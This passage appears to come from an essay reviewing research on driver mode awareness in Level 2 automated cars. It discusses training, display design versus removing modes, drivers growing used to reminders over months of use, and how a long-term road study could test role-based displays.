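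Training could teach the rule before the first take-over. DeGuzman's small experiment suggests that people who learn a system's predictable limits take over sooner, but explicit instructions did not prevent the crashes on Victor's test track. Training therefore seems more useful for teaching people their role than for helping them perform it for an hour. Tinga and colleagues gave guidance for first-time users the lowest priority of their eight requirements and left it out of their prototype, so that the display would have to work without explanation. That was a good way to find unclear symbols, but in a car on sale, an explanation the first time each mode becomes available would be easy to add.

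No experiment has compared a better display with a structural change in the same car. The redesigned display in Gothenburg did not reduce errors, but that does not show that displays are useless. However, removing a mode prevents a driver from confusing it with Level 2, even if she overlooks the symbols on the display. Where two modes differ mainly in what the driver has to do, removing one or separating them seems the better first step, with the display supporting the modes that remain.

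### After the first month

People in these studies saw the displays for only minutes, whereas the commuter would see hers for years. If she switches on Level 2 twice a day on 230 working days, the same reminder to supervise and correct will appear 460 times a year. She may stop reading it, as people do with warnings that never seem to matter. Or the role may have become a habit by then, and she will no longer need the reminder.

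There is little evidence for either outcome. The 103 papers in the 2021 review included only one long-term study of mode awareness in everyday driving, Endsley's six months with a Tesla. Czupi and Shi want researchers to find out whether experienced drivers need less information about their role, and whether a reminder works better if it appears only when the driver is doing something her role doesn't permit. Such a reminder would appear less often, so she would have less opportunity to get used to it, but the car would have to recognise the behaviour reliably.

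A test of a role-based display would have to compare it with a conventional display in ordinary cars for months, and ask drivers at unexpected moments both which mode is on and whether they may look away. BASt designed its two sets of displays for a larger road study, which is meant to try out a new way of measuring mode awareness. The study may therefore establish how to measure mode awareness before anyone can say which display works better.
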